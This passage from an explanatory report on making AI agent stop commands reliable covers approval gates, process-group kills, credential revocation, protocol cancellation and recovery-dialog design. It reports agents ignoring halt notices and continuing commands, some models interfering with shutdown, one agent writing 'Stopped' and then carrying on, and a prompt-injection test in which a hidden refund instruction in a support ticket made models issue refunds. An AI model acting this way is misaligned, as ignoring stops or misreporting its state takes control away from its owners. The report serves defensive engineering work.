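| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

Every reply that combined the calls led to a leak. Repeating the GPT-4o runs gave 121 leaks in 300 with LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 in 300 with LangGraph.js. (SoundGate, an external gate that Khan wrote, held back every one of these actions when he ran them through it.)

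The test workflow determined what would leak, because it put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If the pause had been directly in front of the consequential action, the same reply would presumably have leaked only the harmless lookup, as the random workflows suggest. The live runs show that real models produce parallel calls and that the frameworks then run the one that doesn't need approval, but they don't show that 18% of transfers that need approval run without it.

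It is more worrying when one reply contains two consequential actions and only one has a gate. An agent might ask for approval to release a new version of a program and, in the same reply, announce the release to customers. If the developer gated only the release, the announcement goes out while the owner is still deciding.

Models don't seem to do this often in ordinary customer-service work. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls in τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline conversations written by other researchers. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential call also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o made two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 replies with consequential calls, and Claude never did.

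Results were very different for tasks that plainly call for two changes, such as deploying a program and notifying the team. GPT-4o requested both changes at once in all 500 runs of five such tasks. The researcher wrote these tasks himself and chose them because they have two parts, so 100% isn't a general rate. But two-part tasks aren't rare. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes.

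An attacker can also make a model combine calls this way. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and gave the ticket to four models, 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went through while the test workflow was paused for approval. The workflow placed the refund beside the approval gate, as in the other live runs, so this test has the same weakness. Still, it shows that how often a model combines calls on its own is a poor guide to the risk when someone else can write part of what the model reads.

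Newer models may combine calls more or less often than the ones in the study. That would change these rates but not the framework results, because the framework trials used no model.

Evidence from actual use is thin. Khan found 13 public reports of these failures from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work, five concern parallel approvals and two concern cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after being cancelled or timing out. The reports show that the failures happen outside a laboratory, but the failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many runs went well. None of the five reports about parallel approvals describes an action taking effect while a person was deciding. Only the experiments have shown this, though users may not notice when it happens or may blame the tool.

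The study is a preprint by one author, who also wrote the repair it recommends. Its strongest results are the easiest to check, since another developer can run the small workflows without paying for a model. Some results will probably change when rerun, because LangGraph's developers have already fixed several faults in how the framework handles parallel approvals, although the general barrier was still missing when the study appeared.

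## What makes a stop command hold?

Some ways of stopping an agent depend on the model's cooperation, others on the tool's, and a few on neither. The table lists seven, roughly from weakest to strongest. Each leaves something running, so a reliable stop usually combines several.

| Method | What it halts | What can keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Whatever the model agrees to give up | Everything, if the model carries on |
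| A flag the harness checks | New tool calls and model requests | Tools already running |
| Cancellation passed to tools | Tools that act on it | Tools that ignore it, and requests they have already sent |
| Signals to a process group | Every process in the group | Processes that left the group, and work on other machines |
| Revoking credentials | New access to one service | Local work, open sessions, and tokens the service still accepts |
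| A gate for effects | Effects that must pass through it | Computation, and effects that take another route |
| Cutting the network | Traffic to and from the machine | Local commands, and work other machines have accepted |

### Asking the model

Claude Code's desktop app lets users either send the model a request or interrupt it. According to Anthropic, the stop button interrupts immediately, while Claude reads a typed correction only after the running action finishes. A correction is useful if the agent has chosen a poor file name, but if a ten-minute command is doing damage, the correction could go unread for up to ten minutes.

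A stop request may have no effect even if it arrives promptly. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. After the first or second command, the model received a notice that the operation had been halted and that any AI agent should issue no further commands. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

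Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining job. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the command output. They mentioned it in all 20 trials where it came as a message, so they had evidently noticed the halt and finished the job anyway.

Responses varied by model. When Munirathinam repeated the command-output version, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini again in none. In a further experiment with a simulated task, six models stopped of their own accord in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and the other five models stopped in zero to five each. The agents took 195 more actions in total after the notice.

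These trials only loosely resemble pressing a Stop button. The notice came from the server the agent was working on, and in the six-model experiment it arrived in a tool's output. Attackers also hide instructions in tool output, so a model that had sensibly learned to ignore commands there would score badly. The message version is closer to a typed stop, but it covers only two models, both now old. Munirathinam also points out that the scoring doesn't distinguish an agent that wraps up with two harmless commands from one that disregards the halt.

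The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would ignore its owner, but good evidence that compliance varies too much to rely on. In other experiments, some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task.

### A flag in the harness

A harness can enforce a stop command without relying on the model to obey it. It keeps a flag for each run, sets it when a stop command arrives, and checks it before starting any tool or sending any request to the model. Once the flag is set, the harness does neither, so the model gets no further turns.

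Munirathinam tested a version of this in the six-model experiment. A small program around the agent's loop searched every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it appeared. The program stopped the agent in 120 of 120 trials, with no further tool actions, and never triggered in 60 control trials without a notice.

The result of 120 out of 120 follows from the design, because a loop that has ended can't request another tool. Munirathinam describes it as an engineering validation rather than a behavioral finding. The trials checked the code for bugs with real models, including models that request several tools at once.

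Searching tool output for a stop notice could also let anyone who can put the notice on a web page halt every agent that reads the page. An owner's stop should reach the harness through a channel that web pages and files can't write to.

Joshi's list of design decisions for harness builders includes five clauses that should hold after a harness accepts a stop. A clause is "tested" if it passed a test in his own harness, Crewroom, and "open" if it is unresolved or he found it false there.

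| What should hold after a stop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No tool starts, and the harness creates no model request | Tested |
| The harness withdraws every open approval request from the turn | Tested |
| The chat's helper agents stop and report who stopped them | Tested |
| Whatever the harness later tells the model is true | Open |
| The process runs its closing scripts and exits with its stated code | Open |

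The two open clauses failed in the Ctrl-C trials, where the harness recorded a command as aborted while it was still running and later exited with a success code. A false record can also mislead the model when work resumes. In one of Joshi's corner cases, a stop closes a pending approval request, and the harness reports this to the model as "denied, do not retry". If the mailbox owner later resumed the job, the agent might avoid an action the owner had never refused.

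None of the five clauses requires that a running tool stop. A harness could satisfy the first three while a command kept deleting mail for ten minutes. Joshi's proposed test is stricter, since it also checks that no child process survives. It stops the run before a request goes out, midway through a reply, while an approval is pending, during a slow script, while a tool is running, and during a wait to retry. He would repeat the approval and slow-script cases thirty times, because a stop that arrives at nearly the same moment as another event may fail only occasionally. One stop test in his harness failed once in ten grouped runs, and he never found the cause.

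### Cancellation passed to tools

A stop command halts a running tool only if the harness passes the command on and the tool acts on it. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation*, an account by the makers of an agent framework, divides this work between the framework and the tool. The framework must discard the results of cancelled work, so that late output can't change the agent's state or appear on the screen. The tool must end whatever it started, such as a process, a browser job or a session with an outside provider. Otherwise, the work continues even though it appears on screen to have stopped.

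When the tool or a helper agent runs elsewhere, a protocol specifies what the receiver of a cancellation should do. Of the three protocols in the table, the Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents, MCP connects agents to tools, and A2A connects agents to each other. The MCP rules are from its November 2025 version.

| Protocol | What the receiver should do | What the sender learns |
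|---|---|---|
| MCP, ordinary request | Stop the work, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has finished it or can't cancel it | Nothing, because no acknowledgement follows |
| MCP, long-running task | Try to stop the work. It must mark the task "cancelled" before replying | The task's status, which stays "cancelled" even if the work runs to completion |
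| A2A | Try to cancel the task, or return an error if the task can't be cancelled | The task's state, with no guarantee of success |
| Agent Client Protocol | Stop model requests and tool calls as soon as possible. It must then end the turn with the reason "cancelled" | That the agent has reported its operations as aborted |

The Agent Client Protocol is the most useful of these to someone waiting for confirmation, because the agent should send its final answer only after aborting its operations. The protocol also requires the editor to answer any open permission request as cancelled, much like Joshi's clause on approvals. But it advises the editor to mark unfinished tool calls as cancelled as soon as it sends the cancellation. Until the agent confirms, that label means only that the editor has requested cancellation, and a person could easily think the calls have already stopped.

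MCP's long-running tasks are worse in this respect, since the protocol allows a task to have the status "cancelled" while its work continues. This status doesn't confirm that the work has stopped, so a harness that shows it to its owner still needs to check the mailbox.

A protocol can't force the program at the other end to comply. Munirathinam notes that MCP's specification states this limit for its principles on consent and access control, and leaves their enforcement to the software that implements the protocol. Cancellation also depends on that software.

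### Signals to the whole process group

The operating system can end a local tool that ignores cancellation, provided the harness signals the right processes. ConnectOnion's developers found that their harness did not. In a test, an operator approved a command that waits for 120 seconds, then pressed Stop. The browser showed the tool as interrupted, with an exit code of 1, but the process list still included the shell and the waiting command it had started.

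Killing the shell alone would not have been enough. Suppose the mailbox agent's harness runs a deletion script through a shell:

1. The harness starts the shell as process 400.
2. The shell starts the script as process 401.
3. The owner presses Stop, and the harness kills process 400. The operating system delivers the signal to that process only.
4. Process 401 has lost its parent. The system assigns it a new one, and the script goes on deleting mail.

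On Linux, killing a process doesn't end the processes it has started. Lindstaedt added a warning about this to the documentation of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The problem is likely to appear when a program runs its commands through a shell, as agents do with many of theirs.

The usual remedy is a process group. The harness puts the shell in a new group, which the shell's children join by default, and can then signal all of them at once. On a stop or a timeout, ConnectOnion's repaired tool sends the whole group SIGTERM, which programs can catch to clean up before exiting. After a short grace period, it sends SIGKILL, which no program can catch or ignore, to any processes still running. The repair covers only agents that ConnectOnion hosts, so direct local calls keep the old behavior.

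The developers also changed what their test checks. It starts a real child process, records its process ID, sends the interrupt that the chat would send, and confirms that the process no longer exists. A test that checked only for the "interrupted" label on the screen would have passed before the repair.

Killing tools can also lower the limits calculated for leases. If the harness sends SIGTERM when the lease expires and SIGKILL 5 seconds later, the 46-second limit in the earlier example falls to about 21 seconds for local tools.

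The length of the grace period before SIGKILL is a compromise. During this period, a tool can reverse an unfinished database change, but it can also delete a few more messages. SIGKILL ends the tool immediately, so a database migration that can't safely stop halfway needs a longer period, unless it runs as a transaction.

A signal to a process group misses any program that has started its own session, as background services often do. It also misses work that a command has passed to something outside the group, such as the computer's scheduler or a service that runs containers. Linux control groups keep track of a process's descendants even after they start new sessions, so killing everything in a control group stops more processes than signaling the process group does. Local signals can't reach the mail company's servers.

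### Revoking credentials

An agent needs a password, key or token to use most outside services, and that credential can be revoked at the service. If the mailbox owner removes the agent's access in the mail account's settings, the mail provider can reject further deletions even while the agent keeps attempting them from the unreachable home computer. The owner can remove access from any device that can sign in to the account. Munirathinam names credential revocation, process kills and network cuts as backstops for agents that don't cooperate, but didn't test them.

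Revoking a credential can be slow to take effect. A service that looks up the credential on every request can reject the next one. But many services accept any unexpired token with a valid signature, without checking whether it has been revoked. A token with an hour left could then allow another hour of deletions. Short-lived tokens shorten this delay for the same reason that short leases do.

Revoking access may also leave existing connections open. For example, SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote machine. Removing an SSH key from a server prevents new logins with that key but doesn't end a session in progress, which someone has to close separately.

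Revoking a credential is easier when each agent has its own. If an agent uses its owner's password, changing the password may sign the owner out of everything else, and people hesitate to do that over a mere suspicion. Even after revocation, the agent keeps running and may find another credential on the same machine.

### A gate outside the framework

The frameworks that Khan tested let actions take effect during pauses and after cancellations because nothing checked each action just before its commit point. His repair, SoundGate, adds that check in a separate program. A wrapper around each tool submits the action to the gate and performs it only if the gate answers "release". The submission identifies the run and carries a key that names the action, such as a refund for a particular order. The gate then applies four rules:

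- **Hold until decided.** An action that needs approval waits for the person's decision.
- **Reject for good.** A rejected action stays rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
- **Release once.** The gate releases each action in a run at most once, so a resumed workflow can't repeat it.
- **Fence on cancel.** After a cancellation, the gate drops the run's waiting actions and refuses any that arrive later.

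The gate checks for cancellation first, so tapping Allow after a run has been stopped can't release its action. A worker thread still running after the cancellation would now have to submit its e-mail to the gate, which would block it. A hold affects only the submitted action, so the agent can keep reading other messages while a deletion is on hold.

A stop command holds only if every action with an outside effect passes through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find every tool that needs it, and any tool they miss runs without a check.

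Khan's stronger version makes the operating system enforce the condition. On Linux, he confined the tools so that the gate was the only network address they could reach. A forgotten tool then fails with a network error the first time it tries to send anything, which is inconvenient but safe. Files and messages between programs on the same machine don't cross the network, so he added restrictions to block those routes too. He hasn't built equivalents for other operating systems.

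The gate adds little delay. Khan ran 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench with the gate in place and approved every change immediately. All 20 changes went through. The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while the episodes typically lasted about 37 seconds. When the gate saves each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash can't erase it, the typical delay rises to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. The episodes tested both how much delay the gate adds and whether it blocks legitimate work, but 20 is a small sample for the second question.

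To test whether the gate prevents harm, Khan repeated the framework tests with every effect going through it. The gate blocked all the failures he had measured. He also used software to check a model of the gate's rules through about 75 million possible states. This kind of checking and random testing each exposed a bug, which he fixed. Khan built the gate and ran all these tests himself, so an independent trial would add a good deal to the evidence.

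The gate can't recall an action it has released. If the computer freezes after the gate releases an e-mail but before it is sent, just as it can freeze after checking a lease, the e-mail could still go out after the owner presses Stop. A gate that held the mail password and sent the request itself would shorten the time between release and sending.

Some actions have more than one commit point. A shop may reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. If a person approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the reservation stays in place until somebody cancels it.

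Each action needs its own key, which must stay the same across retries. If a tool generates a new key for every attempt, the gate treats a repeated e-mail as a new one. If two different actions share a key, the gate blocks the second, but that error is at least visible.

A gate must also block actions when it crashes or becomes unreachable, because otherwise anyone could bypass it by taking it down. Khan's wrapper blocks actions in that case.

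A phone without a signal can't send the gate a cancellation. Khan tested a timer that rejects an action if nobody approves or rejects it within a set time. A similar timer could cancel the whole run when the phone's lease expires, closing the fence without a message from the phone. Khan didn't test that combination.

### Cutting the network

If nothing else works, someone can disconnect the executor's machine from the network by unplugging a cable or changing a firewall. New requests then can't reach the mail company. The agent's loop also stalls if its model runs in a distant data centre, because the harness can't get another reply. An agent whose model runs on the same machine can keep going, and so can a local script that deletes files.

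To stop an agent by cutting a network connection, the owner has to cut the executor's connection. If the agent runs in the cloud, unplugging the home router disconnects only the owner, who can no longer see the agent while it keeps running. Cutting the executor's connection also blocks ordinary stop commands and status messages, so it makes sense to send those first.

Briefly cutting an agent's network connection may do very little to stop it. When Joshi broke the connection to the model provider partway through a reply, his harness reconnected and obtained a complete reply within about five seconds in all three runs. Harnesses retry to recover from brief faults, and they can't distinguish a fault from an owner unplugging the cable. A mail program may also keep unsent messages and deliver them when the connection returns. Before reconnecting the machine, somebody needs to end the agent's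 processes and clear anything waiting to be sent.

### Stop categories from machine safety

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, and each has a rough equivalent for AI agents.

| Category | On a machine | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts at once | Kill the processes with SIGKILL |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Send SIGTERM, allow a grace period, then send SIGKILL |
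| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Pause the run and keep it ready to resume |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The same restriction makes sense for agents, because a paused process still exists and a bug or a stray tap could resume it. Category 0 suits an agent that does harm every second it runs, and category 1 suits one that would leave a mess if it stopped abruptly. The comparison with machines such as saws, which slow down and stop without power, is weaker once an agent's action has left its computer, because killing the agent can't recall an e-mail it has sent.

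A category 1 stop for the mailbox agent could go like this:

1. Cancel the run at the gate and save a record of the stop on disk.
2. Set the flag that prevents new tool calls and model requests, and withdraw open approval requests.
3. Pass the cancellation to running tools and to any helper agents.
4. Send SIGTERM to the process groups, wait five seconds, and send SIGKILL to whatever is left.
5. Check for surviving processes, and list any actions whose outcome is unknown.

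Closing the gate comes first because the later steps take several seconds, during which a tool could still submit a deletion.

Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, resetting the emergency stop must not restart the machine. The reset only makes a restart possible, and a person has to start the machine with a separate action. For an agent, resets include restoring a credential, reconnecting the network, restarting the computer and reopening the chat. None of these should resume the old run.

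Some of the recovery features described earlier could break this rule. Cloudflare's framework can resume an interrupted turn automatically, and Claude Code continues an interrupted response when someone opens a session that froze during sleep. Both behaviors are reasonable after an accident but would be dangerous after a deliberate stop, so the harness has to record the stop somewhere that survives a restart and check that record before it recovers anything. SoundGate did its part of this in a test. Khan killed the gate partway through and restarted it from the decisions it had saved to disk, and it still refused actions from the run he had cancelled.

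## What should the person see and be able to do when the interface fails?

A stop that works on the host is of little use to an owner who can't send it or can't tell whether it worked. Both depend on what the interface does after it loses contact with the executor. Many programs show a recovery dialog, such as "Connection lost. Reconnecting…", and a badly designed one can take away control that the owner still had.

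### How a dialog can remove control

A modal dialog blocks everything behind it until the person answers it or the program closes it. Designers use one when the connection is lost so that people don't type into a disconnected page. But often only part of the connection has failed. In Vercel's examples, the agent's reply arrives as a stream, while the Stop button sends a separate request.

Suppose the mailbox owner's phone switches from Wi-Fi to the mobile network and the stream breaks. A second later, a new request to stop the agent would get through. But if a modal dialog covers the Stop button, the owner can't send that request, and the agent keeps deleting mail until the phone reconnects or the lease runs out.

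Users of Google's Antigravity, a coding tool with a separate window for managing agents, have reported similar problems. In the forum post *Antigravity*, a user describes this window freezing with an error message while a task file showed that the tasks were continuing. Reloading helped, but the freeze returned after three to five operations. In *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, a user typed a request to stop a running command. Antigravity then blocked the chat with a message that the executor had not processed the previous input.

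The recovery buttons can also fail. *Remote extension "Reload window" button does not clik* describes a reload button that did nothing after a Cursor user closed a laptop for a few minutes. The only fix the user found was to force-quit the program. *Cant close cursor when lots agents running* describes a dialog whose "close anyway" button was well outside the window when 27 subagents were running.

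None of these users describes a dialog covering a Stop button that would have worked, so the case against modal dialogs is based on reasoning. The reports do show that an interface can block its user while an agent works, so designers should test recovery dialogs with many agents running and after the computer has slept.

### Endless reconnecting and a silent end

In *Reconnecting never finishes*, Cursor user Eugen_Konkov reported that one chat had displayed "Reconnecting" for 30 minutes while other chats worked normally. Cursor's staff judged from the screenshot that the agent had been running tools when the connection dropped, and that the program's attempts to reconnect had failed. They suggested closing the chat and starting a new one. That might restore a working chat, but closing a chat doesn't necessarily stop its agent, and the thread doesn't establish whether this agent was still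 running.

*Agents Window* describes a user who lost the SSH connection to a remote Linux machine twice in about ten minutes on 30 July 2026. Each time, the agent's turn ended without any notice on the screen. The user had to look in the transcript on the remote machine to find that the turn had ended with an error. Cursor's staff confirmed that the missing notice was a known fault and suggested reloading the window. That didn't work, and the user had to quit the program completely.

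The first user was left waiting for a connection that might never return, and the second could have waited for an agent that had already ended. Neither report gives a failure rate, and the first concerns a test build. But a message showing the time of the last contact and offering a next step would have helped both users.

### A better recovery dialog

The mailbox owner could see a dialog that says, "No contact since 18:03:15. The agent was deleting newsletters and may still be working." The dialog has three buttons below this message, Reconnect, Stop and View log, and a way to close it. It sits at the edge of the screen and does not cover the ordinary Stop button.

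The **last contact** time should come from the last message about this run that the phone received from the executor. An open socket or a keepalive isn't enough, as the Unity case showed.

With a lease, the dialog can also estimate when the agent will pause. Suppose the phone sent its last renewal at 18:03:15, in reply to a numbered request from the executor. With a 15-second lease and a 30-second limit on tool calls, no new action should start after 18:03:30, and the last effect should occur by 18:04:00. These times are only as reliable as the executor's checks, so the dialog should present them as estimates.

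A displayed time can easily be wrong. When Joshi fed his harness nothing but overload errors, the screen showed that the harness would give up after ten minutes, but all three runs ended after about five. Two limits applied, and the screen showed only the longer one.

The program should retry by itself, and a **Reconnect** button should trigger an immediate attempt. OpenClaw's *Offline and reconnect* describes a browser dashboard that does this. It first retries after slightly less than a second, and if the failures continue, it spaces its attempts 12.5 to 15 seconds apart. The dashboard stays visible, with the connection status in the sidebar footer. After about a minute without success, a dialog that shows only "Reconnecting" should also suggest another way to reach the agent.

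If the phone can't send a stop request, it should save the request and relabel the button "Stop when reconnected". OpenClaw's dashboard can save a stop request while offline if it has the run's identifier. It doesn't send a request after reconnecting if the request identifies only the conversation, because newer work may have started there.

**View log.** The phone can show its saved copy of the agent's actions, clearly marked with the time of the last entry. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that displays an agent's work in a more readable form, and people in the user study found key elements in the records 38% faster. This result supports making logs readable, although the study didn't test whether people stop a misbehaving agent sooner.

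When the person closes the dialog, a small status line should stay on the screen so the page doesn't look normal again. The line should name the machine where the agent is running. In *Agent Manager chat window "self-deletes" on load error*, an Antigravity chat disappeared from the manager after failing to load, but the agent kept running and its owner could find it in the editor window. Someone who didn't know this could easily assume the agent was gone.

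Apart from the study of readable logs, these recommendations are based on reasoning and existing designs. OpenClaw's documentation shows that a dashboard can work this way but doesn't report how well people use it.

### Running, stopped or unknown

The screen should show "unknown" whenever it lacks recent evidence that the agent is running or stopped. If it can show only "running" or "stopped", it may show the wrong one after losing contact. "Running" should require a message from the executor within the heartbeat limit, and "stopped" should require confirmation from the host. If contact is lost after a confirmed stop, the screen can show "stopped at 18:05, no contact since", because a restart might have resumed the work.

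Users already find themselves in this third state without a label for it. In *Agent Task Stuck After Approval + Terminal Not Working Across Projects*, an Antigravity user suspected that an old task was still running in the background but was "not sure". The user couldn't find a way to kill it, and restarting the interface didn't help. In *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, a Cursor user learned from unexpected file changes and commits that the agent had kept working after the user pressed Stop.

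An agent's message that it has stopped isn't evidence that it has. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, Cursor's staff confirmed that an agent had written "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." The agent then started a new task and kept running commands.

The main objection to an "unknown" state is that people will learn to ignore it. A phone that passes through ten dead spots a day would show it ten times, usually while the agent was working normally. A subtle colour change is probably enough for a short disconnection, with a notification only if the disconnection outlasts the lease or the agent has permission to do something irreversible.

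When the status is "unknown", the program should also check with the server. The Cursor user in *Agent session won't terminate* saw runs listed as active for up to two hours after an answer had appeared, and pressing Stop did nothing. Cursor's staff suspected a display fault. If so, a fresh status from the server would have shown that the runs had ended. In OpenClaw's dashboard, a new reply that the agent is idle can clear an outdated "busy" indicator.

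### Three messages after pressing Stop

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that an interrupt button's value depends partly on how the system handles actions in progress or recently completed. A single "stopped" label doesn't show how the system handled those actions, so the screen should report three stages separately.

| Label | Evidence needed | What may still be happening |
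|---|---|---|
| Stop requested | The phone has recorded the press | Anything, since the request may still be on the phone |
| Stop accepted | The host has replied with the run's identifier, saved the stop and blocked new actions | Tools already running, at home or elsewhere |
| No process left | The host has checked that every process it started for the run is gone | Work on other machines, and effects already handed over |

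In the category 1 stop described earlier, the owner might see "stop requested" at 18:05:10, "stop accepted" a second later and "no process left" at 18:05:16, after the five-second grace period. If the phone loses its signal after the first message, the label should stay at "stop requested" and must not change just because time has passed.

The third message requires checking the operating system's process list. The host should compare both the number and the start time of each process, because operating systems reuse process numbers. It also needs a way, such as a Linux control group, to find processes that left the original process group. If it can't account for all the agent's processes, it can truthfully report only "stop accepted."

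Next to the message "no process left", the screen should list any action whose outcome is unknown, such as "1 e-mail may have been sent". The owner can then check the sent folder instead of searching the whole mailbox.

Joshi's Ctrl-C trials and ConnectOnion's original test support separating the second and third stages. The exact labels are a design choice, and nobody appears to have compared different labels in user tests.

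### A second way to stop

Summer Yue had to run to her computer when her stop messages failed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases and describes agents that people halted by physical or administrative means rather than through the interface that directed them. The databases mostly collect publicly reported failures, so they reveal little about how often an ordinary Stop button works. The incidents still suggest that owners should set up another way to stop an agent before they need it.

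A second interface doesn't necessarily give the person another way to stop the agent. In *Can't stop agent*, Michael_McAlister reported that a Cursor cloud agent was stuck in a loop and could not be stopped from the app or the browser. Trying to archive it also failed. Both interfaces probably sent their requests to the same cloud service, so a fault there would disable both.

The useful question about a backup is which parts it shares with the usual route.

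| Second path | What it avoids | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The chat on another device | The broken phone | The chat service, the owner's account and the host process |
| A command typed at the host computer | The phone, the chat service and the network | Somebody being near the computer |
| A stop address run by a separate program | The chat service and the host process | A network connection to the computer |

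The command and the stop address help only if they work without the host process, because a hung process can't cancel the run. A small separate program should be able to close the gate for effects and kill the run's processes even if the harness doesn't respond. For a cloud agent, the equivalent is a control in the vendor's account settings that shuts down the machine.

The separate program has to verify who sent a stop request. One reasonable method is to give the owner a key that can stop runs but can't start them, read files or approve actions. Each request would carry the run's identifier, the time and a number used only once, all signed with the key, so that someone who recorded the request couldn't use it again. The owner should keep a copy of the key somewhere other than the phone. The agent must not be able to change the key or the program that checks it, or it could prevent itself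 from being stopped.

A stop address that is easy to reach can also let outsiders halt work. Somebody who stole the key for a shop's refund agent could stop it every morning, delaying customers' refunds. Locking the address after several wrong keys would let an attacker lock out the owner by entering wrong keys on purpose. It would be safer to slow down attempts from any source that repeatedly sends wrong keys, notify the owner of every accepted stop through another channel, and require a full login to restart.

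A false stop is usually less harmful than a missed one, so stopping an agent should require less proof than starting one. But an attacker might gain from stopping an agent that watches for intruders or is halfway through a database migration, so those agents need stronger authentication and a person or program ready to take over.

The design of the key and the precautions against misuse are based entirely on reasoning. An owner can at least test the second path by starting a harmless run, disconnecting the usual interface and checking that the second path ends every process.

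### What should happen on reconnection

When the phone reconnects, its screen may be minutes out of date. The phone may also hold a stop, an approval or several messages that the owner entered while it was offline. The phone and the host need to exchange this information in the right order, because a message sent too early could restart work that the owner was trying to end.

**Catching up.** The host numbers each event in a run, such as a tool call starting or an approval request opening. If the phone last received event 418, it requests everything after that, and the host sends events 419 to 437. If the host no longer has some of those events, it sends a full summary of the current state. Joshi recommends reconnecting by numbered events but marks the method as "Believed". He did test a related case, in which a window temporarily stopped reading. His harness paused the model's stream, then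 delivered all the text in order when the window resumed.

The host's record of what the agent did is better than the phone's, but the phone has the better record of what its owner pressed, so neither should simply overwrite the other.

| Phone's record | Host's record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner stopped run 33 | Run 33 is active | Stop it before processing anything else |
| Owner stopped run 33 | Run 33 has ended and run 34 is active | Ask whether to stop run 34 |
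| Run 33 is active | Run 33 ended with an error | Show the error and when it happened |
| Approval request is open | Run has been stopped | Remove the request and refuse any answer |
| A message was sent but not confirmed | No trace of the message | Ask whether to send it again |

As an exception to the second row, the owner's stop should also apply to run 34 if that run automatically continues run 33. The host must therefore record which runs continue earlier ones. Otherwise, a recovery feature could give the agent a new identifier that the old stop doesn't cover. These rules are based on reasoning, though OpenClaw follows a similar principle. After reconnecting, its dashboard doesn't replay arbitrary requests, and it checks for evidence of what happened to any request whose outcome is uncertain.

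**Old approvals.** Once a stop has withdrawn an approval request, the host must refuse a late "Allow" from an outdated screen. Joshi marks this rule as tested in his harness. The chat also shouldn't record the stop as a refusal. *UI doesn't show run button and the command box* describes Cursor making this mistake. An approval box never appeared, and when the user pressed Stop to get out, the chat recorded that the user had rejected the command.

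If the owner lost contact but didn't stop the run, the request can stay open. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, tested OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and found that its server kept a pending request when the interface reattached. This is convenient, but a late approval may rest on outdated facts. For example, the mailbox owner might agree to delete a letter because there was a copy in another folder, but the agent has since emptied that folder.

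Each request therefore needs its own identifier, an expiry time and a record of the facts the decision depends on. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an audit of agent runtimes, found that approvals in several of them have no expiry time of their own. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes approvals that work only once and become invalid if the relevant state changes. For example, if someone approved an invoice payment and the company then blocked the vendor, the approval would no longer permit the payment.

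Cancelling an approval after any change would be too strict. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compared two ways of detecting outdated approvals, checking the whole state for changes and checking only the facts relevant to the decision. Both caught all 15 in scripted cases. In a separate stress set, checking the whole state triggered 74 new reviews, while checking only the relevant facts triggered none. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, so the result shows that checking only the relevant facts can work, but not how many interruptions it would prevent in practice.

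Approving an action from a notification is particularly risky after a disconnection, because the owner may not have seen what changed. Joshi lists the option of letting the owner deny an action from a locked phone but not approve it. The owner would have to open the full request to approve it.

**Messages written offline.** OpenClaw's dashboard saves messages written offline and automatically sends eligible ones after it reconnects and checks the account. If it can't confirm whether an earlier message arrived, it labels that message "Delivery unconfirmed" and offers Retry and Discard. Later messages wait until the owner deals with that one. Discard removes only the browser's copy. It doesn't cancel work the server has already accepted, though someone could easily mistake it for a way to stop the agent.

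Sending a queued message automatically is fine for a question such as "How many are left?" but dangerous for "Yes, go ahead", which may refer to a plan the agent has since replaced. Before sending instructions or permissions, the phone should show them again alongside what happened while it was offline. Joshi's tests check that queued messages survive a restart and that each reaches the model exactly once, but not whether an old message still makes sense.

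**Resuming.** Some systems resume work as soon as the connection returns. *Nexus* (2026) tested this with a small job that read and wrote a file on a user's device. In ten of the 20 runs, the researchers stopped the program connecting the device and started a replacement ten seconds later. All 20 runs finished correctly. The interrupted runs took a median of about 14.5 seconds, and the others took 7.4. For a job this harmless, asking a person to press Resume would only have added delay.

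The mailbox agent needs a stricter rule because the owner may not have looked at the phone when its signal returns. After a deliberate stop, reconnecting must never restart the work, just as resetting a machine's emergency stop must not restart the machine. An agent that paused because it lost contact can keep reading, but it should also wait for its owner before making further changes. This recommendation rests on reasoning, and its drawback is that a paused agent may sit idle for hours after the phone reconnects.

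Before offering Resume, the screen should list what the agent did after the last contact and any actions whose outcome is unknown. Joshi has seen harnesses that block new messages after a crash until the person acknowledges the interrupted turn, which is a sensible default after an unexplained deletion. If the owner chooses Resume after a stop, the harness should start a new run with a new number so the gate keeps rejecting late requests from the old run.

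## Who else can stop the agent, and what must they be able to do?

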